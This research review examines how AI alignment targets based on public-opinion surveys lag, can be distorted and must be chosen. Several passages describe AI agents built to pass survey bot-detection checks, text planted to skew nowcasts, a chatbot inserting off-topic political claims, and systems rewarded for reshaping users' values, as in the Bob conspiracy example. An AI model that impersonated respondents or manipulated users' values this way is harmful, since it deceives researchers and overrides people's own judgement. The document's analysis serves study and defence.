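Models without special training have tracked public opinion poorly. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared daily predictions from nine model set-ups during the 2024 US presidential campaign with five polls. All nine overstated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably. The median prediction was about 60%, about 10 to 15 points above the poll average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80%. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller.

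Giving the models internet access did not consistently help. The comparison isn't exact, because the models predicted voters' answers while three of the polls covered all adults, but that difference is unlikely to explain predictions above 80%.

Besides lacking recent information, models struggle to represent change that happened before their training ended. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, asked seven models to reproduce surveys of cybersecurity staff from 2017 to 2025. The models' answers barely followed changes between years, and they matched surveys from before their training cutoffs no better than later ones. The surveys cover one profession and the models are fairly old, but the result fits the broader evidence.

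In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict a person's answers to some questions from their answers to others. Despite the title, all the questions came from one survey of Taiwan's 2024 elections. The best language model was right 52% of the time, compared with 47% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, reached 58% after training on about 960 respondents.

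The gap was widest on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, where the random forest reached 56% and the language models averaged 23%, even though their prompts included the population's response distributions, which a nowcast has to estimate. A modest number of local answers was far more useful than a language model's general knowledge on the country's most distinctive political question.

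Larger models may close some of these gaps. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, found that predictions of WVS answers improved steadily with training compute. But general ability explained 60% of the variation in accuracy between models for Canada, compared with 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. Better models may therefore help least reliably in the countries that most need a nowcast.

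Forecasting improved more slowly. Ziems and colleagues asked models to predict how individual Americans would answer a 2019 survey from their answers in earlier years, going back to 1986. The best model was right 65% of the time, and the researchers estimated that another 5 points would take over 1,000 times as much computing. They tested models of up to 70 billion parameters without further training or internet search, so current systems could do better than this trend suggests.

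A nowcast also needs a reliable margin of error. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) removed half the answers to survey questions and had language models fill them in, using up to 100 similar respondents as examples. They then estimated how strongly each opinion was related to political ideology. The best model's typical error was about the same as a standard statistical method's, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88–91% of the time. The standard method's intervals contained it about 95% of the time, except when the chance of an answer being missing depended on the answer itself.

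The language models' intervals were least reliable on race and on gender and leadership, where cultural targets are likely to be controversial. In two German election surveys, the best model's intervals contained the true value 78% of the time in both 2021 and 2025, even though the 2025 data came out after its training ended. When the prompt included current human answers, the training cutoff made no visible difference in this comparison.

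### When an estimate becomes another model's target

If one language model's estimate is used as the target for another, the second model can appear accurate because it shares the first one's error. Shared errors are likely because developers train most models on similar text. In the 2024 election study, a new model that put Harris's favourability at 60% would have matched the median model almost perfectly but missed the polls by 10 to 15 points. Training the new model towards that estimate would strengthen the error. If its output then entered the next model's training data, the error could be mistaken for independent evidence.

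Combining several language models might not help, because all nine in that study were wrong in the same direction. Statistical nowcasts are less exposed to this problem, but only if their inputs are real surveys.

A synthetic population can also have realistic answers to each question but unrealistic combinations of answers. For example, it might have the right share of religious people and the right share who accept divorce, but the wrong share who are both. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tests for this error in two surveys. No language model represented the range of real respondents as well as a human sample did. In the main tests, all of them did worse than a crude method that draws each answer separately, ignoring how a person's opinions are connected. The usual question-by-question scores did not reveal this failure, so a developer could use such a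 population to build targets for religious or political subgroups without noticing that the subgroups were wrong.

A small human survey can correct a language model's estimate. Suppose a model predicts that 52% of the population supports a policy. For 300 randomly chosen people, it predicts 53% support, but a survey of them finds only 46%. The developer subtracts this 7-point error from the 52% estimate and gets 45%. Holtdirk and colleagues mention methods of this kind without testing them, and note that their guarantees usually require a representative sample. If the model predicts individuals badly, the correction adds little to what the 300 answers already show.

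Developers can test a nowcast before using it in a target by hiding the latest survey wave, estimating it from earlier data, and comparing the error with that of two simple methods: repeating the last result and extending the past trend. If the nowcast comes from a language model, they should choose a wave whose results came out after the model's training ended, so that it can't have learned them in training. If the nowcast doesn't beat the simple methods, developers have no reason to change the old figure, but they should still widen its margin of error each year. If it does, they can adopt it as a dated, provisional estimate and replace it when the next wave arrives. They should still base alignment scores on human answers and report any comparison with the nowcast separately.

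## Checking for AI influence and deliberate manipulation

When developers correct a model with new survey answers, they assume that AI has not shaped those answers, which is becoming less certain. Chatbots give answers that reflect older opinion, and these influence people who then respond to the next survey. Some people may also distort survey results on purpose, because they have more to gain when the results guide widely used AI systems than when only researchers read them. Developers should check for both problems before adopting new figures.

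### How much chatbots change people's opinions

A chatbot can change people's opinions considerably when they discuss a topic with it, but much less when it has to wait for the topic to come up.

In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts and shifted their answers to a survey afterwards.

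Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of a chatbot. For eight weeks, one version argued against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. Other participants used the normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

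The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely the topic came up. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of those assigned to hidden persuasion still never saw the chatbot mention basic income.

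Studies disagree on how long such effects last. In a side experiment, the same researchers told participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, and about 60% of the resulting shift remained three weeks later. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that the effects of a single AI conversation did not last. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% for at least two months. Distrust also limits persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that a chatbot persuaded participants less if they had first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party.

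A 1-point shift is too small to detect in a typical national survey, where the change between two waves can have a standard error of 2.5 points. A larger sample would reduce this sampling noise, but it would not reduce any distortion caused by chatbots pushing many people in the same direction.

These experiments mostly tested chatbots that argued for a position. In the unintended feedback loop, a chatbot may just present older opinion as normal. This could influence people less than argument does, because the chatbot isn't trying to persuade anyone, or more, because the influence covers many topics and continues for years.

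### A model of the feedback loop

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of this loop. Each person has an AI assistant that keeps a record of the person's values. The record follows the person, while the assistant's behaviour pulls the person back towards the record. Two equations describe the process:

rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

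V is the user's values, and M is the assistant's record of them. E is the set of values that best suits current social conditions. The influence α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its record, and w is how quickly the user adapts to new conditions. The learning rate λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record.

Suppose E drifts in one direction at a steady speed v. Eventually, the user and the record move at the same speed as E, each a fixed distance behind. The record's speed, λ(V − M), must then equal v, so:

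V − M = v ÷ λ

The gap between users and the assistant's record therefore equals the drift speed divided by the learning rate. Putting this gap into the first equation gives the user's distance from E:

E − V = v(α + λ) ÷ (λw)

The paper's default values are 0.1 for the influence, 0.1 for the learning rate, 0.05 for human adaptation and 0.002 for the drift at each time step. With these values, users lag by 0.002 × 0.2 ÷ 0.005 = 0.08. Without AI influence, they would lag by 0.04. Other settings give these results:

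| Setting | Record's distance behind the user | User's distance behind E |
|---|---|---|
| No AI influence | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Default values | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Influence raised to 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Learning rate raised to 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

In the first three rows, the user's lag grows fivefold while the gap between the user and the record stays the same. An evaluator who compared the assistant's record with its user's answers would therefore not detect the influence. Users would also have little reason to stop using the assistant. The paper assumes that people use an assistant less as its record becomes less accurate, but its formula gives a 99.8% probability of use at a gap of 0.02.

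Repeated surveys might not reveal AI's influence either. Once the lag has settled, users' values change at the same speed as they would without AI, only later. The surveys would show a temporary slowdown while the lag grew from 0.04 to 0.08, and researchers could easily mistake this slowdown for an ordinary pause in a trend.

A static survey target resembles an assistant that never updates its record (λ = 0). In the model, users of such an assistant follow the drift at w ÷ (α + w) of its speed, which is one third with the default values, so they fall further behind for as long as the drift continues. The comparison is loose because the model describes an assistant's record of one person, not a national average.

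### Value lock-in

Value lock-in occurs when systems trained on a society's past values keep those values from changing. To study it, Tomašev and colleagues simulated a sudden change in social conditions and measured how long people took to adapt. People took longer to adapt as AI influence increased, and much longer when the influence was above 0.25 and the learning rate was below 0.1, because the AI then pulled them strongly toward an outdated record of values.

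The effect could be greater if social conditions themselves depend on people's values. Laws and institutions partly follow public opinion, so people who adapt slowly may also slow institutional change. The paper calls this "double stagnation" and derives the resulting speed of change:

speed = outside drift ÷ (1 + (κ ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ))

Here κ is how quickly institutions respond to opinion. If κ is 0.05, an invented value, society changes at half the speed of the outside drift when there is no AI influence, and at a third of the drift's speed with the default influence. Unlike the temporary slowdown, this one is permanent.

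The model's numbers are simulation settings, not estimates from real people, and its time steps don't correspond to months or years. In the model, everyone has an assistant and the population is fixed, so it leaves out generational replacement, one of the ways national opinion changes. The simple formulas also assume steady drift in one direction, but opinion in some countries in the World Values Survey changed direction.

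The model's most debatable assumption is that some values suit current conditions best and that people benefit from moving towards them. If conditions reward giving up protections for human rights, the model treats resistance as a failure to adapt. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and note that attachment to older values could then protect people. The equations therefore show how AI could delay a change in values, but not whether the delay would be harmful.

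The same problem affects one of the paper's remedies, in which an assistant reduces its influence when its user falls behind. Someone would first have to decide which values the user should catch up with. Updating the record faster avoids that judgement, but the researchers warn that it could make the system swing back and forth.

### When a model changes its own target

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system changes the values by which people will later judge it. For example, widespread use of AI may make people more willing to let AI act independently. A survey would then record greater approval of AI independence, which the use of AI had itself encouraged.

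Chatbots' influence on public opinion could raise a model's alignment score without any improvement in the model. Suppose a model's estimate of a country's support for a policy is 60%, when the survey figure is 50%. If chatbots raise support to 54% by the next wave, the model's error falls from 10 points to 6. The new survey and score are both accurate, but the score now partly measures the model's influence.

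To check for AI influence, a developer can save the model's answers before fieldwork begins and see whether opinion moves towards them. The survey should also ask people how often they use AI and whether they discuss politics or moral questions with it. If frequent users have moved towards the model's answers and similar non-users have not, AI influence is a plausible explanation. But frequent users may differ in ways the survey doesn't record, so this isn't proof. Randomly assigning people to different chatbots, as Velez and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence.

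### AI-generated respondents

Someone could deliberately manipulate a survey by using AI to pose as respondents. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered questionnaires as an invented person and passed nearly all the standard checks for careless or automated answers. A one-sentence instruction could make it favour a country or party. Westwood calculated that a few dozen such respondents could have changed which candidate appeared to lead in close polls before the 2024 US election.

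Moving a survey target usually takes more fake respondents than reversing a narrow lead. If a share f of the sample is fake and every fake respondent agrees with a statement, measured support rises from p to:

p + f(1 − p)

Raising support from 50% to 55% therefore requires fake respondents to make up 10% of the sample, or 167 alongside 1,500 real people.

Researchers disagree about how common AI respondents are. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They then used the five best tests on respondents from seven online platforms. The share who failed at least one test ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), compared with 2.4% in person. Prolific's rate was not statistically distinguishable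 from the in-person rate.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific found fewer cases. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. It used only participants with good records, and Westwood objected that outside researchers could not test Prolific's detection tool. Still, both studies found MTurk to be by far the worst source.

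Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one questionnaire is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a panel that tracks identities, devices and past behaviour. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction still matters because an attacker has to get many accounts onto a panel and then have them invited to the right survey.

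Cost is a weaker defence against political manipulation than against ordinary fraud. Zhang and colleagues asked an expert who knew their tests to build an agent that could pass them. The agent was never caught, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1. That loss would deter someone who takes surveys for money, but a government or campaign could run 167 such agents for about $1,000, plus the cost of setting up the accounts.

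A sudden increase in responses is one warning sign. Responses to the survey in *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* jumped from 32 in the first three weeks to 2,334 in the fourth, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them. Unusually complete responses are another sign. In *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys*, suspected bots skipped 5% of questions on average, compared with 13% for probable humans. A careful attacker could avoid both signs by adding a few respondents at a time and leaving some questions blank.

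A single answer may reveal little about whether AI wrote it. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors did little better than chance when an AI agent completed the whole survey. Combining clues from all of a respondent's answers raised the detection score from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.75, removing suspected AI respondents would still remove many real people. Some suspected bots are human. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people in other countries who fill in surveys for money, often with little English.

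The best defence is a probability sample, in which researchers draw names or addresses at random from the population, so an attacker can't simply sign up. *Public opinion trends in American society* adds that face-to-face interviews, which the General Social Survey has used, almost eliminate the risk of AI respondents. National values surveys that use these methods are much safer than the online panels often used for nowcasts.

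An invited person can still ask a chatbot to answer a web questionnaire. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons. The European Social Survey will use only self-completion from 2027, so it will need to watch for AI help even though it chooses its own sample.

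### Respondents who hide their views

Real people may also give false answers because they fear punishment or disapproval, which researchers call preference falsification. If a government starts jailing its critics between two survey waves, measured support for it may rise while private opinion stays the same or falls. A developer who adopted the new figure would be training a model on answers people gave out of fear.

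People may be lying in a survey if their answers to an interviewer differ from those they give in private, or if refusals and "don't know" answers rise sharply on a few political questions. Neither sign proves that they are lying, since changing how a survey is conducted can affect answers for other reasons.

A list experiment lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own view. Researchers show half the sample four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

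This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 600 people in each half and a typical standard deviation of one statement, the standard error is about 6 points, compared with about 1.4 points if all 1,200 people were asked directly. List experiments are therefore better for checking whether a direct question is badly wrong than for measuring small changes between waves.

Defences against false answers and against AI respondents can conflict. People may be more honest without an interviewer, but an interviewer can confirm that a real person is answering. A survey can combine the two by having an interviewer visit the respondent and hand over a tablet or a sealed form for sensitive questions.

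### Missing questions

A government can also influence a target by preventing interviewers from asking a question. The remaining answers may be honest, but the country's overall score omits the subject the government wanted to avoid.

The Inglehart–Welzel map shows how much this can matter. The map combines 13 components from ten questions. Daryani and colleagues kept a component for a country only if more than half of the respondents had usable answers in every wave they studied. Nine of the 40 countries lost at least one component, including these six:

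| Country | Components kept | Missing subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 8 of 13 | Importance of God, perseverance in children, respect for authority, homosexuality, petitions |
| China | 10 of 13 | Importance of God, religious faith in children, petitions |
| Egypt | 10 of 13 | Importance of God, abortion, homosexuality |
| Peru | 10 of 13 | Abortion, national pride, homosexuality |
| Hong Kong | 11 of 13 | National priorities, petitions |
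| Turkey | 11 of 13 | Abortion, homosexuality |

China's position on the traditional-secular axis therefore uses no direct question about religion. Iraq's position on the self-expression axis uses only three of the usual five components: national priorities, happiness and trust in other people. It leaves out the questions on homosexuality and petitions, although tolerance and political participation are central to what the axis is meant to measure.

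A single missing component can change a country's average substantially. If a country scores 1 unit lower on one of five components than on the other four, leaving that component out raises the country's average by 0.2 units, about as much as the average error of the models that Daryani and colleagues tested.

These gaps don't prove that governments blocked the questions. A national team may have dropped a question to save time, judged it too risky for interviewers, or had problems with its data. The rule also removes a component from every wave if it is missing from just one. Political interference is more likely when a question disappears after a change of government or a new law, or when several related questions go missing together.

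The developer should ask the national team why a question is missing and record the reason with the target. To estimate the effect of the gap, the developer can recalculate other countries' positions without the missing components. If those positions move by 0.2 units, the developer should treat China's or Iraq's position as uncertain by at least that much. The developer shouldn't fill the gap with a language model's estimate, because that would hide the fact that evidence is missing.

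### Campaigns timed to fieldwork

Someone who knows when interviews will take place can try to change opinion just before or during them. The interview period may be short. For example, Argentina's latest public WVS answers come from 16 days of interviews in July 2017.

A campaign could therefore keep distorting the target after its effect on people has faded. Suppose advertisements raise support for a policy by 5 points during fieldwork, and support returns to normal within three months. The target would stay 5 points too high until the next survey.

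A company could also run such a campaign through its own chatbot. Velez and colleagues note that in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Their own results suggest that anyone who tried this before a survey would face a tradeoff, because hidden persuasion changes opinion very little and open persuasion is easier for users and regulators to notice.

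Comparing early and late interviews can reveal a manipulation campaign only if its effect is large. With 600 people in each group and opinion near 50%, a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance. People who answer early may also differ from those who are harder to reach.

A better defence is to ask the affected questions again a few months later, with a new sample, before changing the target. This tests whether the change in opinion lasted, whatever caused it, so the developer doesn't have to decide which campaigns count as manipulation. There is no neutral way to make that decision, because ordinary elections and public debates change opinion too. Survey organisations can also keep exact interview dates private until fieldwork ends.

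### Text planted to influence nowcasts

Nowcasts that use news or social media are easier to manipulate, because an attacker can change the estimate just by publishing enough text for the nowcasting system to find, without persuading anyone or entering a survey panel. Pi, Miao and colleagues showed that even randomly chosen news can make a model's predictions much less accurate.

A sudden change in the text-based estimate that doesn't appear in polls is a likely sign of AI influence or manipulation. Large numbers of similar articles, or many posts from recently created accounts, are also suspicious. The developer should save the text behind every estimate so that others can check the estimate after websites change or delete their pages.

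It is safest to use online text only to decide when a new poll is needed. If developers include it in an estimate, they can limit its influence by taking the median of several sources. Suppose two polls put support at 44% and 46%, while a text-based estimate puts it at 58%. The average is 49.3%, but the median is 46%. If the text-based estimate were 80%, the average would rise to 56.7% and the median would still be 46%.

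Comparing sources works only if they are independent. Two polls that recruit from the same online panel could contain the same fake respondents, and two language models could draw on the same planted articles. The developer should check who recruited the respondents, who paid for each survey and where the data came from.

### Why frequent updates attract manipulation

Frequent updates give manipulators more opportunities and faster results. A group that wants chatbots to present a policy as popular before an election could benefit from distorting a poll that enters the target that week, but not one that enters it two years later. The group can also check the published target to see whether an attempt worked, and try again. The data that arrive most often, from online panels and websites, are also among the easiest to distort.

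A static target is vulnerable in a different way, because one successful manipulation can distort it for years. Suppose a single survey overstates support for a policy by 10 points. A target that adopts the result in full and keeps it for nine years is 10 points too high throughout. In a nowcast that gives each yearly poll a weight of 0.39, the same error raises the estimate by 3.9 points. Accurate polls then reduce the error to 2.4 points after one year and 1.5 after two. To keep the nowcast almost 10 points too high, a manipulator would have to distort the poll every year.

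A group that benefits from the old figures can keep them in use without falsifying anything, by opposing new surveys or finding reasons to reject their results. Developers can also train a model to reproduce the published answers in a static target, which raises its score without making it more accurate about the country on other questions.

Waiting to adopt a new target protects against some of these problems. For example, a developer could accept small changes on the normal schedule but require a second, independent survey before adopting a change of more than 5 points. Waiting helps against a campaign whose effects fade, but not against fake respondents if the second survey uses the same panel. It also slows the response to a real change after a war or economic crisis. To reduce this drawback, the developer can publish the new result immediately as provisional and keep using the old target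 until the second survey is done.

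## Deciding which changes to adopt and who decides

A survey can show that opinion in a country has changed, but not whether an AI system should change with it. If a model only describes the country, it should nearly always use the most recent reliable figures. If the target shapes how the model behaves towards people, someone has to choose whether to use the opinions people hold now, those they held at some earlier date, or those they may come to hold. At present, AI companies mostly make that choice themselves.

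### Five possible targets

Suppose that support for a policy was 60% in 2005 and 40% in the latest survey, from 2024. A nowcast puts it at 37% in 2026, and a forecast puts it at 30% in 2040. A developer could defend any of these targets:

| Whose opinion counts | Target (%) |
|---|---|
| Latest measured opinion | 40 |
| Estimated present opinion | 37 |
| Opinion at a fixed date, 2005 | 60 |
| Weighted average (0.2 for 2005, 0.6 for 2024, 0.2 for 2040) | 42 |
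| Expected future opinion | 30 |

The targets differ by up to 30 points, even though everyone accepts the same survey results.

The latest survey result is the easiest to check, because anyone can look it up. A nowcast reduces the delay, but it depends on assumptions about drift and polling error that few members of the public could challenge. A fixed date needs less explanation than the other two options and keeps the model's behaviour stable, much as a constitution limits what a passing majority can do.

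### Weighting past, present and future values

The idea of a weighted average comes from the philosophy of individual choice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks how people should decide when their values have changed or will change. In one example, Fernando can commit now to giving 10% of his pension payments to charity once he retires. He wants to do this, but he expects by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

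Pettigrew compares a person to a university, which consists of its past, present and future members. The present self is the chief executive and should decide on behalf of all the others, by choosing the option that does best on a weighted average of their utilities (numbers for how much each self values an outcome):

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

The weight α depends on how closely a past or future self is connected to the present one. The connection may come from shared memories and beliefs, from shared values, or from one self having benefited from the other's sacrifices. In the Cardiff University blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew adds that the present self may be allowed to give its own values a bit more weight. The averaging covers only values, so the present self still relies on its current beliefs about the facts.

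Applied to a country, this approach would give past generations some influence over how a model behaves, but none over what it reports about present opinion. The difficulty is choosing the weights. In the example above, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give a target of 46%, while weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 give 37%. Connectedness is little help in choosing between them. If a past generation gets more weight for sharing today's values, its opinion counts least where it differs most from today's, which is where including it would matter.

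Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt the method even for individuals, saying that it raises hard questions about how to weight each period of a life and ignores the unity that makes someone a single person. The second worry has less force for a country, which does consist of different people. But a developer who weights a country's past against its future is deciding for other people, whereas Fernando at least decides for his own later self.

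### Anticipating moral progress

A model trained on present opinion may help preserve present moral mistakes, as one trained in a slave-owning society would have helped preserve slavery. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether AI systems could learn how values change and anticipate later ones.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to train two language models for each century from the 13th to the 21st. These models stood in for the people of their time. A set of 5,104 questions placed every model on 19 value dimensions, such as how it chose between conflicting moral rules. An AI system then moved through the centuries and faced three tasks:

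- In PG-Follow, it learned each century's preferences in turn and had to stay close to that century's values.
- In PG-Predict, it received the same information but scored more for being close to the values of later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, its answers also trained the human stand-in, so that it could speed up or hold back the change in human values. The score measured how close the stand-in came to later values.

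Qiu and colleagues compared a system that retrained on each century's preferences with two that extrapolated from past changes. They used two standard training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first builds a model of what people prefer, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns directly from people's choices. The table shows the best score for each approach. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a task.

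| Task and training method | Follow current values | Simple extrapolation | More complex extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow, RLHF | 4.275 | 6.238 | 6.753 |
| PG-Follow, DPO | 7.034 | 6.947 | 6.678 |
| PG-Predict, RLHF | 23.251 | 27.156 | 29.489 |
| PG-Predict, DPO | 31.683 | 31.328 | 30.073 |
| PG-Coevolve, RLHF | 38.645 | failed | failed |
| PG-Coevolve, DPO | 36.650 | 36.538 | 38.959 |

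Simple extrapolation never came first. A system that followed current values without making predictions scored highest on PG-Predict. The more complex method did best on PG-Coevolve with DPO, but with RLHF it damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and they found that their stand-ins reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. The experiment gives developers no reason to replace a country's measured opinion with a forecast of its future values.

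Another problem is that the scores for PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve treat values as better simply because they came later. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral because they didn't assume in advance which way morality would move, but if the nine centuries had ended with a return to slavery, a system that anticipated it would have scored well. Almost all the documents are also in English, so a developer who used these trends to set a target for Bangladesh would be applying the history of the English-speaking world to it.

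### When a system can influence the values it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that the choice of moment becomes harder once an AI system can change people's values. In their model, a person's state of mind, θ, determines how they judge each of the system's actions, and those actions can change θ. If R is the person's rating of an action, two natural goals for the system are:

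initial values: R(action 1, θ₀) + R(action 2, θ₀) + R(action 3, θ₀) + …

values at the time: R(action 1, θ₀) + R(action 2, θ₁) + R(action 3, θ₂) + …

In one example, a system can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first exposure at −100, but once he believes, he rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has three or more steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 is better than leaving him alone. A system that sticks to his initial values won't convert him, but if he starts as a believer, it will keep him one and pull him back if he ever changes his mind.

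Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals and found a serious flaw in each. They discuss individuals, but six of the goals have a rough parallel among survey targets:

| Whose judgement the system serves | Parallel survey target | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at the start | Frozen at one date | Locks in old values |
| The person's at each moment | Latest opinion | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
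| The person's at the end | Expected future opinion | Ignores any objection people had beforehand |
| What the person would have thought without AI | Opinion corrected for AI influence | Gives up on improvements that AI could help people make |
| One set of values judged correct | Approved changes only | Somebody has to decide which values are correct |
| Every state of mind the person could reach | Changes that old and new opinion both accept | May rule out doing anything |

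Of the remaining two goals, one forbids all influence, which often leaves the system unable to act. The other makes the system consider only its next step, which doesn't prevent influence that works immediately.

Regular updates don't necessarily solve the problem. If developers ask Bob for his preferences again after his conversion, he will say that he wants more conspiracy theories. Similarly, a new survey can't undo the influence of chatbots on opinion, because the answers already reflect it.

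Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single best rule exists, but they are cautiously optimistic that an AI system might find compromises people accept, since people help friends whose values change without having a theory of how to do it. For a survey target, the realistic aim is therefore a rule whose flaws people know about and can object to.

### Following every change

The main argument for following changes in public opinion is that developers have no mandate to do otherwise. A company in California that decides Indonesians were right in 2006 and wrong in 2018 is overruling people who never chose it and can't vote it out. Following every change at least treats all countries alike, whichever way their opinions move.

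Tracking public opinion also means following its reversals. Approval of army rule in Bangladesh rose sharply between 1996 and 2018, so a model that tracked opinion there would have become more favorable to army rule. If hostility to a religious minority rose during a war, such a model would begin to treat that hostility as normal when members of the minority most needed fair treatment from it.

Support for army rule is a special case, because acting on it can leave people unable to change course later. A military government may ban the parties and newspapers that help people reconsider, and frightened respondents may then hide their views from interviewers. The best reason for following public opinion is respect for people's ability to make up their own minds, which doesn't justify helping them lose that ability. This argument doesn't cover every unwelcome reversal, since a country can become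 less tolerant of gay people while still holding free elections.

### Freezing the target

A frozen target protects against sudden reversals and last-minute manipulation, but it gives permanent authority to the people who answered on one date. That date is often arbitrary, set by when the survey happened to run. Freezing the latest WVS results would fix the target for the United States at 2017 and the target for India at 2023.

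The problem is worse if developers choose the date deliberately, because anyone who can see the past results can pick the year in which their own view was most popular. A developer can avoid this by announcing the date before the survey takes place, but the results will still become outdated. The developer will eventually treat the opinions of people who have since died as neutral, while leaving out adults who were children at the time of the survey.

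### Adopting only approved changes

A developer could instead follow public opinion when it becomes more tolerant and ignore it when it becomes less tolerant. The model's behaviour would still seem to be based on what the public thinks, but the developer would be choosing which changes to adopt according to its own values.

A developer who accepts only increases in a survey target will overstate support even when opinion is stable. Suppose support for a view stays at 50% and each survey has a standard error of 1.8 points. The target will be the highest result so far, which averages about 52% after five surveys and about 53% after ten. If support really rises to 60% and then falls back to 50%, the target stays near 60%.

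A more defensible filter judges how a change came about instead of where it leads. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that alignment should govern AI's influence on how people form their preferences. Among other things, they want changes in values to be endorsed on reflection, based on good information and free of manipulation. By this standard, a developer might accept a fall in support for immigration after a long public debate but reject the same fall after a campaign of invented crime stories.

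Changes that come from reflection are hard to tell apart from noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the 60 choices in each session were repeats. On average, people changed their answer to the same choice 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to have switched to a simpler way of deciding, while others seemed to change at random. Their choices alone didn't show which changes came from reflection.

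National value surveys provide even less information because they usually interview each person only once. Random changes of mind can also hide real ones. If one in ten answers to a yes-or-no question is switched at random, a true rise in support from 30% to 50% will appear as 34% to 50%.

To test whether people keep a new opinion after reflection, researchers could ask them for their reasons or give a random sample time to study the issue before answering. But someone has to choose the study materials, and Kanwal and Tran point out that asking about a preference helps to form it. In a classic experiment, more people favoured a medical treatment when researchers described its results as survival rates instead of death rates, although the odds were identical.

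### A fixed floor of rights

One compromise is to fix a minimum set of basic rights and let the target follow public opinion on other questions. A model would never treat torture as acceptable, however many people approved of it, but it could follow changing views on working hours or on how formally to address a stranger. This limits the harm from reversals in public opinion.

Somebody has to decide which changes in opinion to adopt, and human rights treaties are the obvious starting point because governments from many cultures have joined them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, guarantees the right to vote in genuine periodic elections, and Bangladesh joined it in 2000. A developer who declined to follow a shift in Bangladeshi opinion towards army rule could therefore cite Bangladesh's own commitment.

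The treaties are less helpful on other questions. The Covenant permits the death penalty for the most serious crimes, while a separate 1989 protocol commits countries that join to abolition. Whether opposition to executions belongs in the floor depends on which document the developer uses. The Covenant doesn't mention sexual orientation. In 1994, the committee that monitors it concluded that its ban on sex discrimination covers sexual orientation, but some governments reject that interpretation. A floor based on the treaties is therefore also tied to a date, and its meaning changes as lawyers reinterpret them.

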